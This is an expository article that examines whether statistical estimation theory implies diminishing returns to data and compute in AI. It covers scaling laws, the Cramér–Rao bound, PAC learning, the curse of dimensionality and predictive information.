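# Does Statistical Estimation Theory Imply Diminishing Returns to Data and Compute in AI?

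## What does it mean for returns to data and compute to diminish?

Estimation theory is the branch of statistics that studies how accurately we can infer an unknown quantity from limited data. Its most familiar result is that the typical error of a sample mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the random sample. For example, if we estimate a population's average height by measuring randomly chosen people, halving the typical error takes four times as many people, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number. Because modern AI systems also learn from data, some writers have concluded that AI must likewise gain less and less from each addition to its training data and to the computing power used to process it.

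Stone (2025), in *Why Bigger Training Sets Must Yield Diminishing Returns*, gives the simplest version of the argument. A system that sorts images into cats and dogs must estimate where each class lies. The uncertainty of an estimated mean falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of training items, so Stone calculates that one more item can supply at most ½ log₂((n+1)/n) bits of information. Because that amount shrinks as n grows, Stone finds it "inevitable that the performance of any AI system suffers from diminishing returns", whatever the task, model size or training algorithm. The economist Scott Sumner reached a similar conclusion without mathematics on the website Econlib in November 2024. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much.

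"Diminishing returns" can mean several things here, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another, so we need some terms to tell them apart.

### Estimators, samples and losses

An estimator, such as the sample mean, is a rule that turns a sample into a guess about something unknown. Its guesses vary from sample to sample. Their variance is their average squared distance from their mean, and their standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If single observations have standard deviation σ, the mean of n of them has standard deviation σ/√n, provided the observations are independent and identically distributed. This means that they all come from the same population and that none carries information about the others. For example, measuring the same ten people a hundred times each gives a thousand measurements, but far fewer than a thousand independent observations of the population.

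A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The penalty for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it after the first three words. This penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The average penalty over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity.

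Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to lower the loss on the training text. Researchers then compute a test loss on text they held back. Test loss is the relevant measure for an argument about returns, because a large enough model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising that text.

Most of the empirical data and much of the theory concern pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code,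 among other things. Claims about pretraining loss therefore cover only part of what goes into a finished product.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations.

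No model can bring its test loss to zero. "I really like" may continue with "chocolate" or with "jazz", and no amount of study settles which. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call this unavoidable part the irreducible loss and identify it with the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. The rest is the excess loss, the part that learning can remove. The Chinchilla study wrote the total as a sum, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains term by term:

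$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the irreducible loss, the middle term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the last term is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers fit formulas like this to the losses of trained models and call them scaling laws.

Subtracting the irreducible loss, E, can greatly change how two models compare. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to estimate E at about 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached a loss of 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. Those losses differ by 7%, but after subtracting E, the excess losses are 0.044 and 0.089, a factor of two apart. The estimate of E is uncertain, though. The paper also tries a value just under 0.638, the highest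 its measurements allow, which leaves Kimi-K2-Base with almost no excess loss.

### Four claims under one name

People who say that returns to data or compute are diminishing may mean any of these:

- *Per unit*: each added example, token or operation improves the model less than the one before it.
- *Per doubling*: each doubling of the data or compute improves the model less than the previous doubling did.
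- *Shortfall against the trend*: a new model does worse than the scaling law fitted to earlier models predicted.
- *Value per dollar*: each further dollar buys less capability, or less of whatever people want the capability for.

Stone's bound shows how returns can diminish per training item but not per doubling of the data. Going from 1,000 items to 1,001 adds at most 0.0007 bits, and going from a million to a million and one adds at most 0.0000007. But each doubling adds at most half a bit, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. A system whose results fell exactly on this curve would also be on trend, so there would be no shortfall to explain.

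Returns measured in value may not diminish. Suppose each item of data costs the same, and customers will pay three times as much for a system with half a bit more precision. Each doubling of the data, which adds that half bit, then doubles the cost of the data and triples the income. These prices are invented, but estimation theory doesn't rule them out because it doesn't deal with prices.

Real charts have this shape too. When OpenAI released its model o1 in 2024, it published a plot of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against the logarithm of compute, and the points lay close to a straight line. Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) interprets the plot as showing very serious diminishing returns. That is right for returns per unit of compute, but a straight line on such a plot means that returns per doubling of compute are constant.

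Kaplan and colleagues use "diminishing returns" in yet another way, close to the economics textbook example of a farmer who keeps adding workers to a field of fixed size. They found that performance improves predictably as long as model size and data grow together, but that returns diminish when one grows while the other stays fixed. They estimate that a model eight times as large needs roughly five times the data to avoid this bottleneck. Their warning leaves open how much performance improves when both inputs grow.

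### The arithmetic of a power law

Scaling laws usually give excess loss as a power of the resource. If X is the amount of data or compute and a is the scaling exponent, then

$$L(X) - L_{\infty} = A\,X^{-a},$$

where L∞ is the irreducible loss and A is a constant. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, draw out what follows. The marginal gain from one more unit is aA/X^(a+1), which shrinks as X grows for every positive a, so any power law has diminishing returns per unit. Multiplying the resource by ten multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−a). Doubling the resource leaves 2^(−a) of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/a) times the resource.

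| Scaling exponent | Excess loss left after one doubling | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase | Resource needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.05 | 97% | 89% | about a million times |

The top row is the square-root law for averages, and the bottom row is near what Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute in 2020. Both are power laws with diminishing returns per unit, but a developer facing the second would need a budget about 250,000 times larger to get the same halving from the same starting point. A theorem about averages might support the claim that returns in AI diminish, but nearly everything a planner would want to know depends on the exponent.

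Whether a power law gives diminishing returns per doubling depends on whether one measures the amount of excess loss removed or the fraction. With an initial excess loss of 1 and an exponent of 0.5, successive doublings leave 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35, so they remove 0.29, then 0.21, then 0.15. The amounts shrink, but each doubling removes the same 29% of the remaining excess loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the amounts removed are 0.034, 0.033 and 0.032. Over a modest range, a small exponent is therefore better described as giving low and almost steady returns per doubling, although people often call these returns steeply diminishing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that with small exponents, large multiplicative increases in compute may produce only modest additive reductions in loss.

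Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor, so their exponents apply to the whole loss. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.95. Forethought uses the same paper to show that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute, or twenty doublings. If the formula includes a floor, the exponent applies only to the loss above it, and halving the total loss may be impossible with any amount of data or compute. If the irreducible loss is 0.593 bits per byte, no model can halve Kimi-K2-Base's loss of 0.638.

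The exponent is an empirical measurement. Zhao and Ren note that it describes one family of models over the fitted range, and that changing the data or training method can shift both the slope and the floor.

### Which claim is in dispute

Sumner wrote his post just after Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, called Orion internally, had missed its performance target, and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns from their efforts to build newer models. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has followed scaling research for years, replied in the comments on Econlib that everyone in the field already knew data had diminishing returns. Researchers had measured them extensively, he wrote, and used the resulting power laws to forecast and design their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." He found the rumours interesting because they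 suggested that "something has gone wrong above and beyond the predicted power law". On his web page, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, he uses "diminishing returns" only for results worse than an extrapolation of the known scaling laws.

Branwen then listed what might have happened, and a headline about diminishing returns could describe any of these possibilities. Training might have broken down. It might have run normally but produced a model that predicted text less well than it should have. The model might have predicted text as well as forecast while its scores on relevant benchmarks did not improve, or the scores might have risen while users were unimpressed. Or the companies might not have scaled up very far. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. At an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute reduces the loss to 81%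 of its previous value and a tenfold increase reduces it to 89%, so a successor with only ten times the compute should look like a smaller step even if the scaling law holds.

He is right about where the disagreement lies. Nobody who works with scaling laws disputes the per-unit claim, so a theorem that proves it adds nothing to what they know. Theorems about averages cannot establish a shortfall against the trend, which requires comparing a new model with a fitted curve. Whether there is such a shortfall is still disputed. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), a report from AI100, Stanford's long-running study of the field, says that scaling is hitting limits. Two weeks later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026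 than from 2022 through 2025. Their comparison is by date, however, and Raschka remarks that he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, the faster fall in loss could reflect either a better scaling law or just much more spending.

Still, Branwen's usage would leave no word for a predictable thousandfold rise in cost, which investors have every reason to care about. Forethought grants that AI progress over time has been impressive and that the scaling laws are remarkably smooth, but argues that progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures. It adds that financial returns could scale much better than the technical measures, perhaps well enough for each additional dollar to earn more than the last. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, allows for the same possibility. It cites a projection in which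 a billion-dollar version of a model would pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version 90%, but observes that shrinking improvements may still justify their cost, since a small one might unlock a valuable or dangerous capability. It also notes that users had already beaten both figures by applying existing models more inventively.

Sceptics can accept that progress is fast. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, writes of "sharp diminishing returns" and says that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, but he still expects AI to improve incredibly rapidly by the standards of nearly any other technology. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) goes further and predicts that developers with little compute will approach the performance of the best models overall, because the largest firms will gain so little from their extra compute. This conclusion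 about capability does not follow from the shape of the loss curve alone. It also requires that differences in training loss capture the differences in capability that matter, and the paper argues for that premise separately, using benchmark data and theory. Henighan and colleagues had already found a case that counts against this premise. When they adapted image-generating models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had nearly reached its floor.

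## What do the classical theorems prove about error and sample size?

The square-root law for averages is the simplest of a family of theorems that relate error to sample size. Others cover models with many parameters, classifiers, and curves of unknown shape. Under these theorems, halving the error may take twice as much data or tens of millions of times as much, depending on what is being estimated and what can be assumed.

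### The square-root law

Suppose we have n independent observations, each with variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the observations has variance nσ². Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so the mean has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, measuring 400 people instead of 100 halves the typical error of their mean height, from 0.7 to 0.35 cm, and quarters the average squared error, from 0.49 to 0.12 cm². The exponent is therefore 0.5 for the typical error and 1 for the squared error, so we need to know which loss a rate refers to before we can interpret it.

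The law requires independent observations with finite variance, but they don't have to follow a bell curve. If every pair of observations has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.01, the mean of any number of observations is no more precise than the mean of 100 independent ones.

### The Cramér–Rao bound and a way round it

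Could a cleverer formula get more out of the same sample than the mean does? In the 1940s Harald Cramér, C. R. Rao and several others independently found a limit. It depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to a change in the unknown quantity θ:

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(X;\theta)\right)^2\right].$$

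If changing θ slightly would hardly alter the probabilities of what we observe, then we learn little about θ from each observation, and I(θ) is small. Independent observations contribute equal amounts of information, so n of them contribute nI(θ). An estimator is unbiased if its estimates average out to the true value of θ, whatever that value is. The Cramér–Rao bound is that every unbiased estimator has a variance of at least 1/(nI(θ)).

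For the mean of a normal distribution, I(θ) is 1/σ². The bound is therefore σ²/n, which is the variance of the sample mean, so no unbiased estimator has a lower variance. For a success rate p, the information per trial is 1/(p(1−p)). If a baseball player gets a hit in 25.4% of his turns at bat, then after 90 turns no unbiased estimate of that rate can have a standard deviation below about 0.046.

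The bound also needs regularity conditions, which can fail in ordinary problems. For example, if waiting times are spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum, we can estimate the maximum from the longest wait observed. The typical error of this estimate falls as 1/n, much faster than 1/√n.

The restriction to unbiased estimators matters more. An estimator that always answers "170 cm" has no variance at all, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it is biased. That estimator is useless, but some biased estimators are better than any unbiased one. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, considered p unknown means, with one observation of each and a standard deviation of 1. The obvious method takes each observation as the estimate of its own mean. Its total expected squared error is p, the lowest that any unbiased method can reach. James and Stein instead multiplied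 all the observations by

$$1-\frac{p-2}{\lVert X\rVert^2},$$

where ‖X‖² is the sum of their squares. This usually pulls the estimates towards zero. When p is at least three, the total expected error is lower than p whatever the true means are. If they are all zero, it is 2 instead of p, and it climbs back towards p as they move away from zero.

The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* applies a version of this to 18 baseball players, using their batting averages over 90 turns at bat to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking each average towards the group average cut the total squared error from 0.0425 to 0.0218. It lowered the top player's average from 0.345 to 0.283, and he went on to hit 0.298. But shrinkage can make the estimate worse for a player who really is exceptional. In simulations, it raised the typical error for Roberto Clemente,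 one of the best hitters of his time, from 0.049 to 0.077.

So the Cramér–Rao bound does not limit all learners. But shrinkage helps mostly when data are scarce. With ten true means all equal to 1, the James–Stein formula cuts the expected squared error by 38% if there is one observation of each, but by less than 1% if there are a hundred. Shrinkage reduces error early in the learning curve but does not change the eventual 1/n rate.

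### The cost of each parameter in log-loss

Classical theory also covers cross-entropy, or log-loss, the usual score for language models. It assumes that the learner uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, summarise the argument. Near the best parameters the loss is shaped like a bowl, so the excess loss is about half the squared distance from the bottom, in units that the Fisher information sets. In those units, each of the d estimated parameters misses by a random amount with variance 1/n. Each one therefore adds 1/(2n) to the expected excess loss, and the total is

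$$\text{excess loss}\approx\frac{d}{2n}.$$

With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, this formula gives an excess loss of 0.005 nats, the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms. Another 1,000 examples would halve it. Mourtada and Gaïffas note that, for large samples, no estimator, including biased ones such as James–Stein, has a lower worst-case excess loss across a small neighbourhood of the true parameters.

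The formula is an approximation for large n. For a few simple models, Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, give the exact excess loss, with proofs by versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. If the only unknown is the variance of a normal distribution, the exact excess loss is 0.073 nats at ten observations, 0.030 at twenty and 0.0052 at a hundred. The approximation gives 0.050, 0.025 and 0.005. They also prove that every further observation reduces the loss, and by strictly less than the one before. In the normal example, the eleventh observation removes 0.0091 nats and the twenty-first removes 0.0017. This proves the per-unit claim about diminishing returns literally, but only for these models.

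The survey *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes Amari and Murata's result that the expected test loss is H₀ + d/(2n) and the expected training loss is H₀ − d/(2n), where H₀ is the irreducible loss. As data accumulate, test loss therefore falls towards H₀, while training loss rises towards it. Training loss is below H₀ because a fitted model fits its own training data better than even the true probabilities would.

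All of this assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model family, which is rarely the case. Mourtada and Gaïffas explain that when it doesn't, the loss of maximum likelihood still approaches that of the best model in the family, with a gap that shrinks as 1/n, but the best model's loss may be well above the irreducible loss. An "effective" number of parameters, which can be arbitrarily large, then replaces d.

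The theorems also show that the error rate a learner can guarantee may depend heavily on what the learner is allowed to do. In logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, let d be the number of parameters, n the number of examples, R a bound on the size of the inputs and B a bound on the size of the weights. Earlier work had proved that a learner whose answer must be a member of the model family cannot, in general, guarantee a better rate than the smaller of BR/√n and de^(BR)/n. Mourtada and Gaïffas avoided this limit by constructing a learner whose predictions fall outside the family, and they proved a rate of (d + B²R²)/n for it. With BR = 10, ten parameters and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, the earlier limit is 0.1 and the new rate is 0.011.

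Parametric theory predicts that error falls faster with more data than it does in language models. Its exponent is 1, twice the highest in the earlier table of exponents, and the exponents that researchers fit to language models are well below 1. For example, putting Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens into d/(2n) gives 0.025 nats, and ten times the data would reduce that to 0.0025. These figures aren't serious predictions, since neighbouring tokens aren't independent and neural networks violate other conditions of the theorem.

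### Learning to classify

A classifier gives only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", and its error is the fraction of new cases it gets wrong. The standard theory is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s and Valiant in 1984. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines the learner's task as producing, with probability at least 1−δ, a classifier with error at most ε. The learner must do this for every possible source of data and for every target rule in a given family. The sample complexity is the smallest number of labelled examples with which some learner can meet this requirement.

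That number depends on how flexible the family is. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some rule in the family produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the family shatters. For example, rules that label a number positive only when it is above some cut-off can label a single point either way, but they can never label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative, so their VC dimension is 1. Linear classifiers with k numerical inputs have VC dimension k + 1.

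Suppose first that the family contains a perfect rule, so a single mistake eliminates a candidate. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time passes n random checks with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 1% after 459 checks. A rule that is wrong 0.1% of the time takes about ten times as many checks to eliminate, so the required sample grows as 1/ε. Hanneke cites a lower bound of (d−1)/(32ε) examples, where d is now the VC dimension, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. He also proves that some learner needs at most a constant multiple of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. For a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, the lower bound is 3,125 examples for 1% error and 31,250 for 0.1%.

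If no rule in the family is perfect, the learner can't discard a rule for making one mistake, because the best rule makes mistakes too. It has to estimate error rates, so the square-root law applies again. A sample of 10,000 cases is barely enough to tell an error rate of 50% from one of 51%, because the observed rate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, which puts the two rates only two standard deviations apart. The sample complexity becomes (d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant, where ε is now the excess error over the best rule in the family. Halving that excess takes four times the data instead of twice.

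Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study a case in between. Every input has one correct label, so there is no noise, but the family may not contain the correct rule. If there is a finite limit on how many inputs any two rules in the family can disagree on, then a learner that also memorises the labels it has seen needs a sample that grows only as 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Without such a limit, the 1/ε² requirement applies again. The rate for an image classifier could therefore depend on a property of the family that has little to do with what the images show.

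### The curse of dimensionality

The results so far start from a family of limited size. Suppose instead we know only that some outcome is a smooth function of d measurements, plus noise. The statistician Charles Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982), worked out the best possible rate for this problem. (He is not the Stone of the cats-and-dogs argument.) *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) writes the result for squared error as

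$$\inf_{\hat f}\;\sup_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat f-f\rVert^2\;\asymp\;n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

Here s is the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the function has, and d is the number of measurements. The left side is the minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best estimator on the function that is worst for it. The sign ≍ means equality up to constant factors.

We can derive the exponent from the square-root law. Suppose we divide the space of measurements into cells of width h and fit a simple curve in each. A function with smoothness s departs from such a curve by about hˢ, which adds about h²ˢ to the squared error. Each cell contains about nhᵈ observations, so noise adds about 1/(nhᵈ). Narrower cells reduce the first term but increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are about equal, at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error of about n^(−2s/(2s+d)).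 High dimensions require far more data because each cell needs its own observations, and cutting each axis into ten gives 100 cells in two dimensions but ten billion in ten dimensions.

With s = 2, the rate worsens like this:

| Number of measurements, d | Exponent for squared error | Data needed to halve squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
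| 100 | 0.04 | 67 million times |

Richard Bellman called this kind of exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* also uses the formula to find the largest number of dimensions that a given amount of data can handle. If s = 2 and constant factors are ignored, a trillion examples are enough for a typical error of 0.1 in up to 20 dimensions. A small photograph has thousands of pixels. If classifying photographs were as hard as estimating the worst smooth function of their pixels, nobody could have trained an image classifier.

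Real problems evidently have more structure than smoothness. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) points out that Stone's rate is optimal, so a faster rate requires further assumptions about the function. One such assumption is that the function is a sum of functions that each depend on a single measurement. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) recounts that the rate is then n^(−2s/(2s+1)). With s = 2, the exponent is 0.80 for any fixed number of measurements, so at d = 100 halving the error takes 2.4 times the data instead of 67 million times.

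The data may also lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) describes methods that benefit from such a surface without having to find it or know its dimension. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, conclude more generally that "dimensionality itself is rarely the fundamental obstacle", because structure can make an otherwise hopeless problem manageable. We therefore can't determine a model's exponent just by counting its inputs.

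### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the worst case

Only some of these results are limits on learning, though people often quote the others as limits too. An upper bound guarantees that a particular learner's error will be no higher than some value, but the error may be far lower, and another learner may do better still. A lower bound establishes that no learner of a stated kind can get its error below some value. An argument that AI must face diminishing returns needs lower bounds, because an upper bound doesn't rule out better performance.

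PAC learning shows that treating an upper bound as a limit can be misleading. For decades, the standard upper bound on sample size for families containing a perfect rule had an extra factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke removed it with a learner that takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. Ben-David and colleagues note that the factor is unavoidable for learners that must output a rule from the family, but a majority vote need not belong to the family.

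A lower bound that covers every learner may still be uninformative about a particular dataset, because it usually concerns the worst source of data in a large class. For example, the proof of the d/ε bound in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a source in which one input appears with probability 1−4ε and d rare inputs share the remaining 4ε equally. Any combination of labels on the rare inputs is possible, so the learner can only guess the label of a rare input it hasn't seen.

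If d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the rare inputs make up 4% of cases. A learner that remembers every example it has seen starts with an error of 2% and reaches 1% after about 17,000 examples. Its error then falls much faster than 1/n, to about 0.04% at 100,000 examples, and doubling the sample to 200,000 cuts it about 55-fold. To keep the learner's error near the lower bound at 100,000 examples, we have to switch to a different source, where the rare inputs make up only 1% of cases and the expected error is still 0.18%. Standard proofs of Stone's lower bound similarly use functions whose bumps get narrower as n grows.

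In *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues object to this feature of PAC theory because a developer draws all the examples from one source, while the theory allows the source to change with the sample size. The PAC rate is the upper envelope of many learning curves, and every one of those curves may fall faster than the envelope. The paper shows that for some families of rules, the error can fall exponentially on every fixed source. For the cut-off rules above, however, every learner has some fixed source on which its error falls no faster than 1/n.

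So a lower bound of this kind can refute a claim that a learner will do well on every source in the class. To use it to forecast how well a learner will do on English text, we would need a reason to think that English text is about as hard as the worst case, and the theorems don't provide one.

The theorems also assume that as n grows, the learner gets more draws from the same population and uses them to estimate the same thing. A developer who adds the first thousand chemistry textbooks to a corpus of web pages changes the population, so σ²/n for web pages can't be used to calculate what the textbooks add. Changing the model can also put the learner on a different error curve. In a problem with 100 measurements, for example, exploiting additive structure raises the exponent from 0.04 to 0.80. The theorems describe how error falls along each curve, but they don't limit how often researchers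 can move to a better one.

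## Does information theory force diminishing returns on every learner?

In every theorem so far, the rate of improvement depends on conditions such as a fixed number of parameters or a smooth function. Two recent papers try to avoid such conditions. Stone bases his limit on the amount of information in the training set. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, instead counts the tasks a system can solve and relies on the fact that this number cannot exceed the total number of tasks.

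### From the standard error to half a bit per doubling

Stone measures uncertainty by its entropy. If our uncertainty about a number follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the entropy in bits is

$$H=\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,s^2)\approx 2.05+\log_2 s,$$

so halving s removes exactly one bit. For the mean of n training items, s is σ/√n. Substituting this gives

$$H(n)\approx 2.05+\log_2\sigma-\tfrac12\log_2 n,$$

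and one more item therefore removes

$$H(n)-H(n+1)\approx\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n+1}{n}\ \text{bits}.$$

The spread of the data, σ, cancels out, so the formula is the same for noisy items as for clean ones. Stone then appeals to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If we know the world only through a dataset, no processing of that dataset can increase the information we have about the world. Training processes data, so Stone concludes that no training algorithm can avoid the limit.

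Even for a single number, the formula isn't a true maximum. Stone calls it one because a bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same standard deviation. That gives upper bounds on H(n) and H(n+1), but subtracting one bound from the other doesn't give an upper bound on the difference between H(n) and H(n+1). The waiting times with an unknown maximum are a counterexample. The error in the estimated maximum falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so each observation removes about log₂((n+1)/n) bits, twice the amount Stone's formula gives. That amount still shrinks as n grows.

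### One number or billions

A bigger problem is that the formula measures what we learn about one number. Its total for ten trillion items, about seven times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text, is ½ log₂(10¹³), or about 22 bits. That is enough to locate one number three million times more precisely than a single observation does, but it is less than a computer needs to store three letters.

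Language models evidently store far more than that. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random data, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their smallest models, which had 500,000 parameters, could store 1.8 million bits. Stone could object that memorised noise contains no information about the population the data came from, but models store facts at a similar rate, and facts can be useful beyond the training set. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts.

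So how much can a learner find out if it has many things to estimate? Clarke and Barron answered this in 1990 for a model with k unknown parameters. For large n, the total information that n examples supply about the parameters grows as

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n\ \text{bits}.$$

Stone's result is the case k = 1. For any k, the curve has the same shape but is k times as high, so each doubling of the data supplies k/2 bits instead of half a bit. The same result gives the earlier formula for excess loss, d/(2n), which is the slope of this curve if we use natural logarithms and write d for k. So the information that the next example supplies about the parameters equals the excess loss at that point.

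Even this formula can't be taken literally for large neural networks. For Chinchilla it gives 1.4 trillion bits, or 20 per parameter, which is more than five times the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. The formula assumes that the data have already determined every parameter fairly precisely, so it doesn't describe a learner that keeps discovering new things to estimate.

### Three ways for information to accumulate

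Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, provide one. They asked how much the first N observations in a sequence reveal about everything that comes after them, and called this amount the predictive information. It is a property of the data, so we can define it without mentioning any model. They found three kinds of growth:

| Predictive information | Example | Supplied by the Nth observation | Supplied by each doubling of N |
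|---|---|---|---|
| Stays finite | A repeating signal whose starting point we don't know | Soon almost nothing | Soon almost nothing |
| Grows as (k/2) log₂ N | A rule with k unknown parameters | Falls as 1/N | k/2 bits |
| Grows as N^ν, with ν between 0 and 1 | A smooth curve of unknown shape | Falls as 1/N^(1−ν) | 2^ν times as much as the previous doubling |

They illustrated the three kinds with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In one chain, each spin influenced only its neighbours, with a strength that never changed. Only the latest spin helped predict the next one, so a longer record added nothing. In another chain, the strength changed every 400,000 spins, so an observer had one number to learn and the information grew logarithmically. In the last chain, distant spins also influenced each other, by amounts that changed at the same intervals. Longer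 stretches revealed weaker and weaker long-range influences, and the information grew as a power of N.

For a smooth curve of unknown shape, the power law arises because more data allow narrower cells, as in the derivation of the rate for smooth functions. In the one-dimensional case that Bialek and colleagues worked out, the number of useful cells and the information both grow as √N. The learner keeps adding new quantities to measure, as well as measuring the same ones more precisely.

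English text may belong to this kind too. In 1951 Claude Shannon had readers guess the next letter of a passage. Hilberg reanalysed the results in 1990 and found evidence of a component that grows as √N, and Ebeling and Pöschel found the same in long texts such as *Moby Dick*. Bialek and colleagues treat these findings as a hint. If the findings are right, each doubling of the text supplies about 41% more information than the doubling before it, even though each letter supplies less than the last.

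We can't tell which kind of growth to expect by counting parameters. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, studied data generated by a neural network with infinitely many units. They proved that the average excess loss over T examples is at most

$$\frac{\text{information in the learned model}}{T}+\text{misspecification error},$$

where the second term is the cost of approximating an infinite network with a finite one. The numerator is the information the learned model contains about the true network, measured for the whole model and not for one number. In their example it grows only logarithmically with the learned network's width. With ten inputs and a million examples, widening the network from 10,000 to 100,000 units increases the first term of their bound by about half and cuts the second to a tenth. The first term falls almost as fast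 as 1/T, although the true network has infinitely many parameters, because a limited number of its units carry most of the weight. In *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, the deciding quantity is likewise not the number of parameters but the density of candidate models that are close to the truth.

### What survives of Stone's conclusion

Stone's conclusion is correct for one broad class of problems, and we can prove it without his formula. Suppose a source of tokens is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time. Let ℓ(N) be the average loss of an ideal predictor that has seen N tokens. Seeing one more token can't make an ideal predictor worse on average, so ℓ(N) never rises. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, the irreducible loss.

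The excess loss therefore shrinks towards zero. It equals the information that the next token supplies about the pattern, so that information also shrinks towards zero and never increases along the way. This holds for all three kinds of growth. A closely related result is that as we collect more data, a smaller and smaller fraction of it is useful for prediction. Bialek and colleagues call this "a law of diminishing returns".

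The proof does not show how quickly the gains shrink. If predictive information grows as N^0.95, the contribution of each token falls as N^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as much data. A planner who knew only that the contribution tends to zero could not distinguish this source from one that adds no predictive information after the first page.

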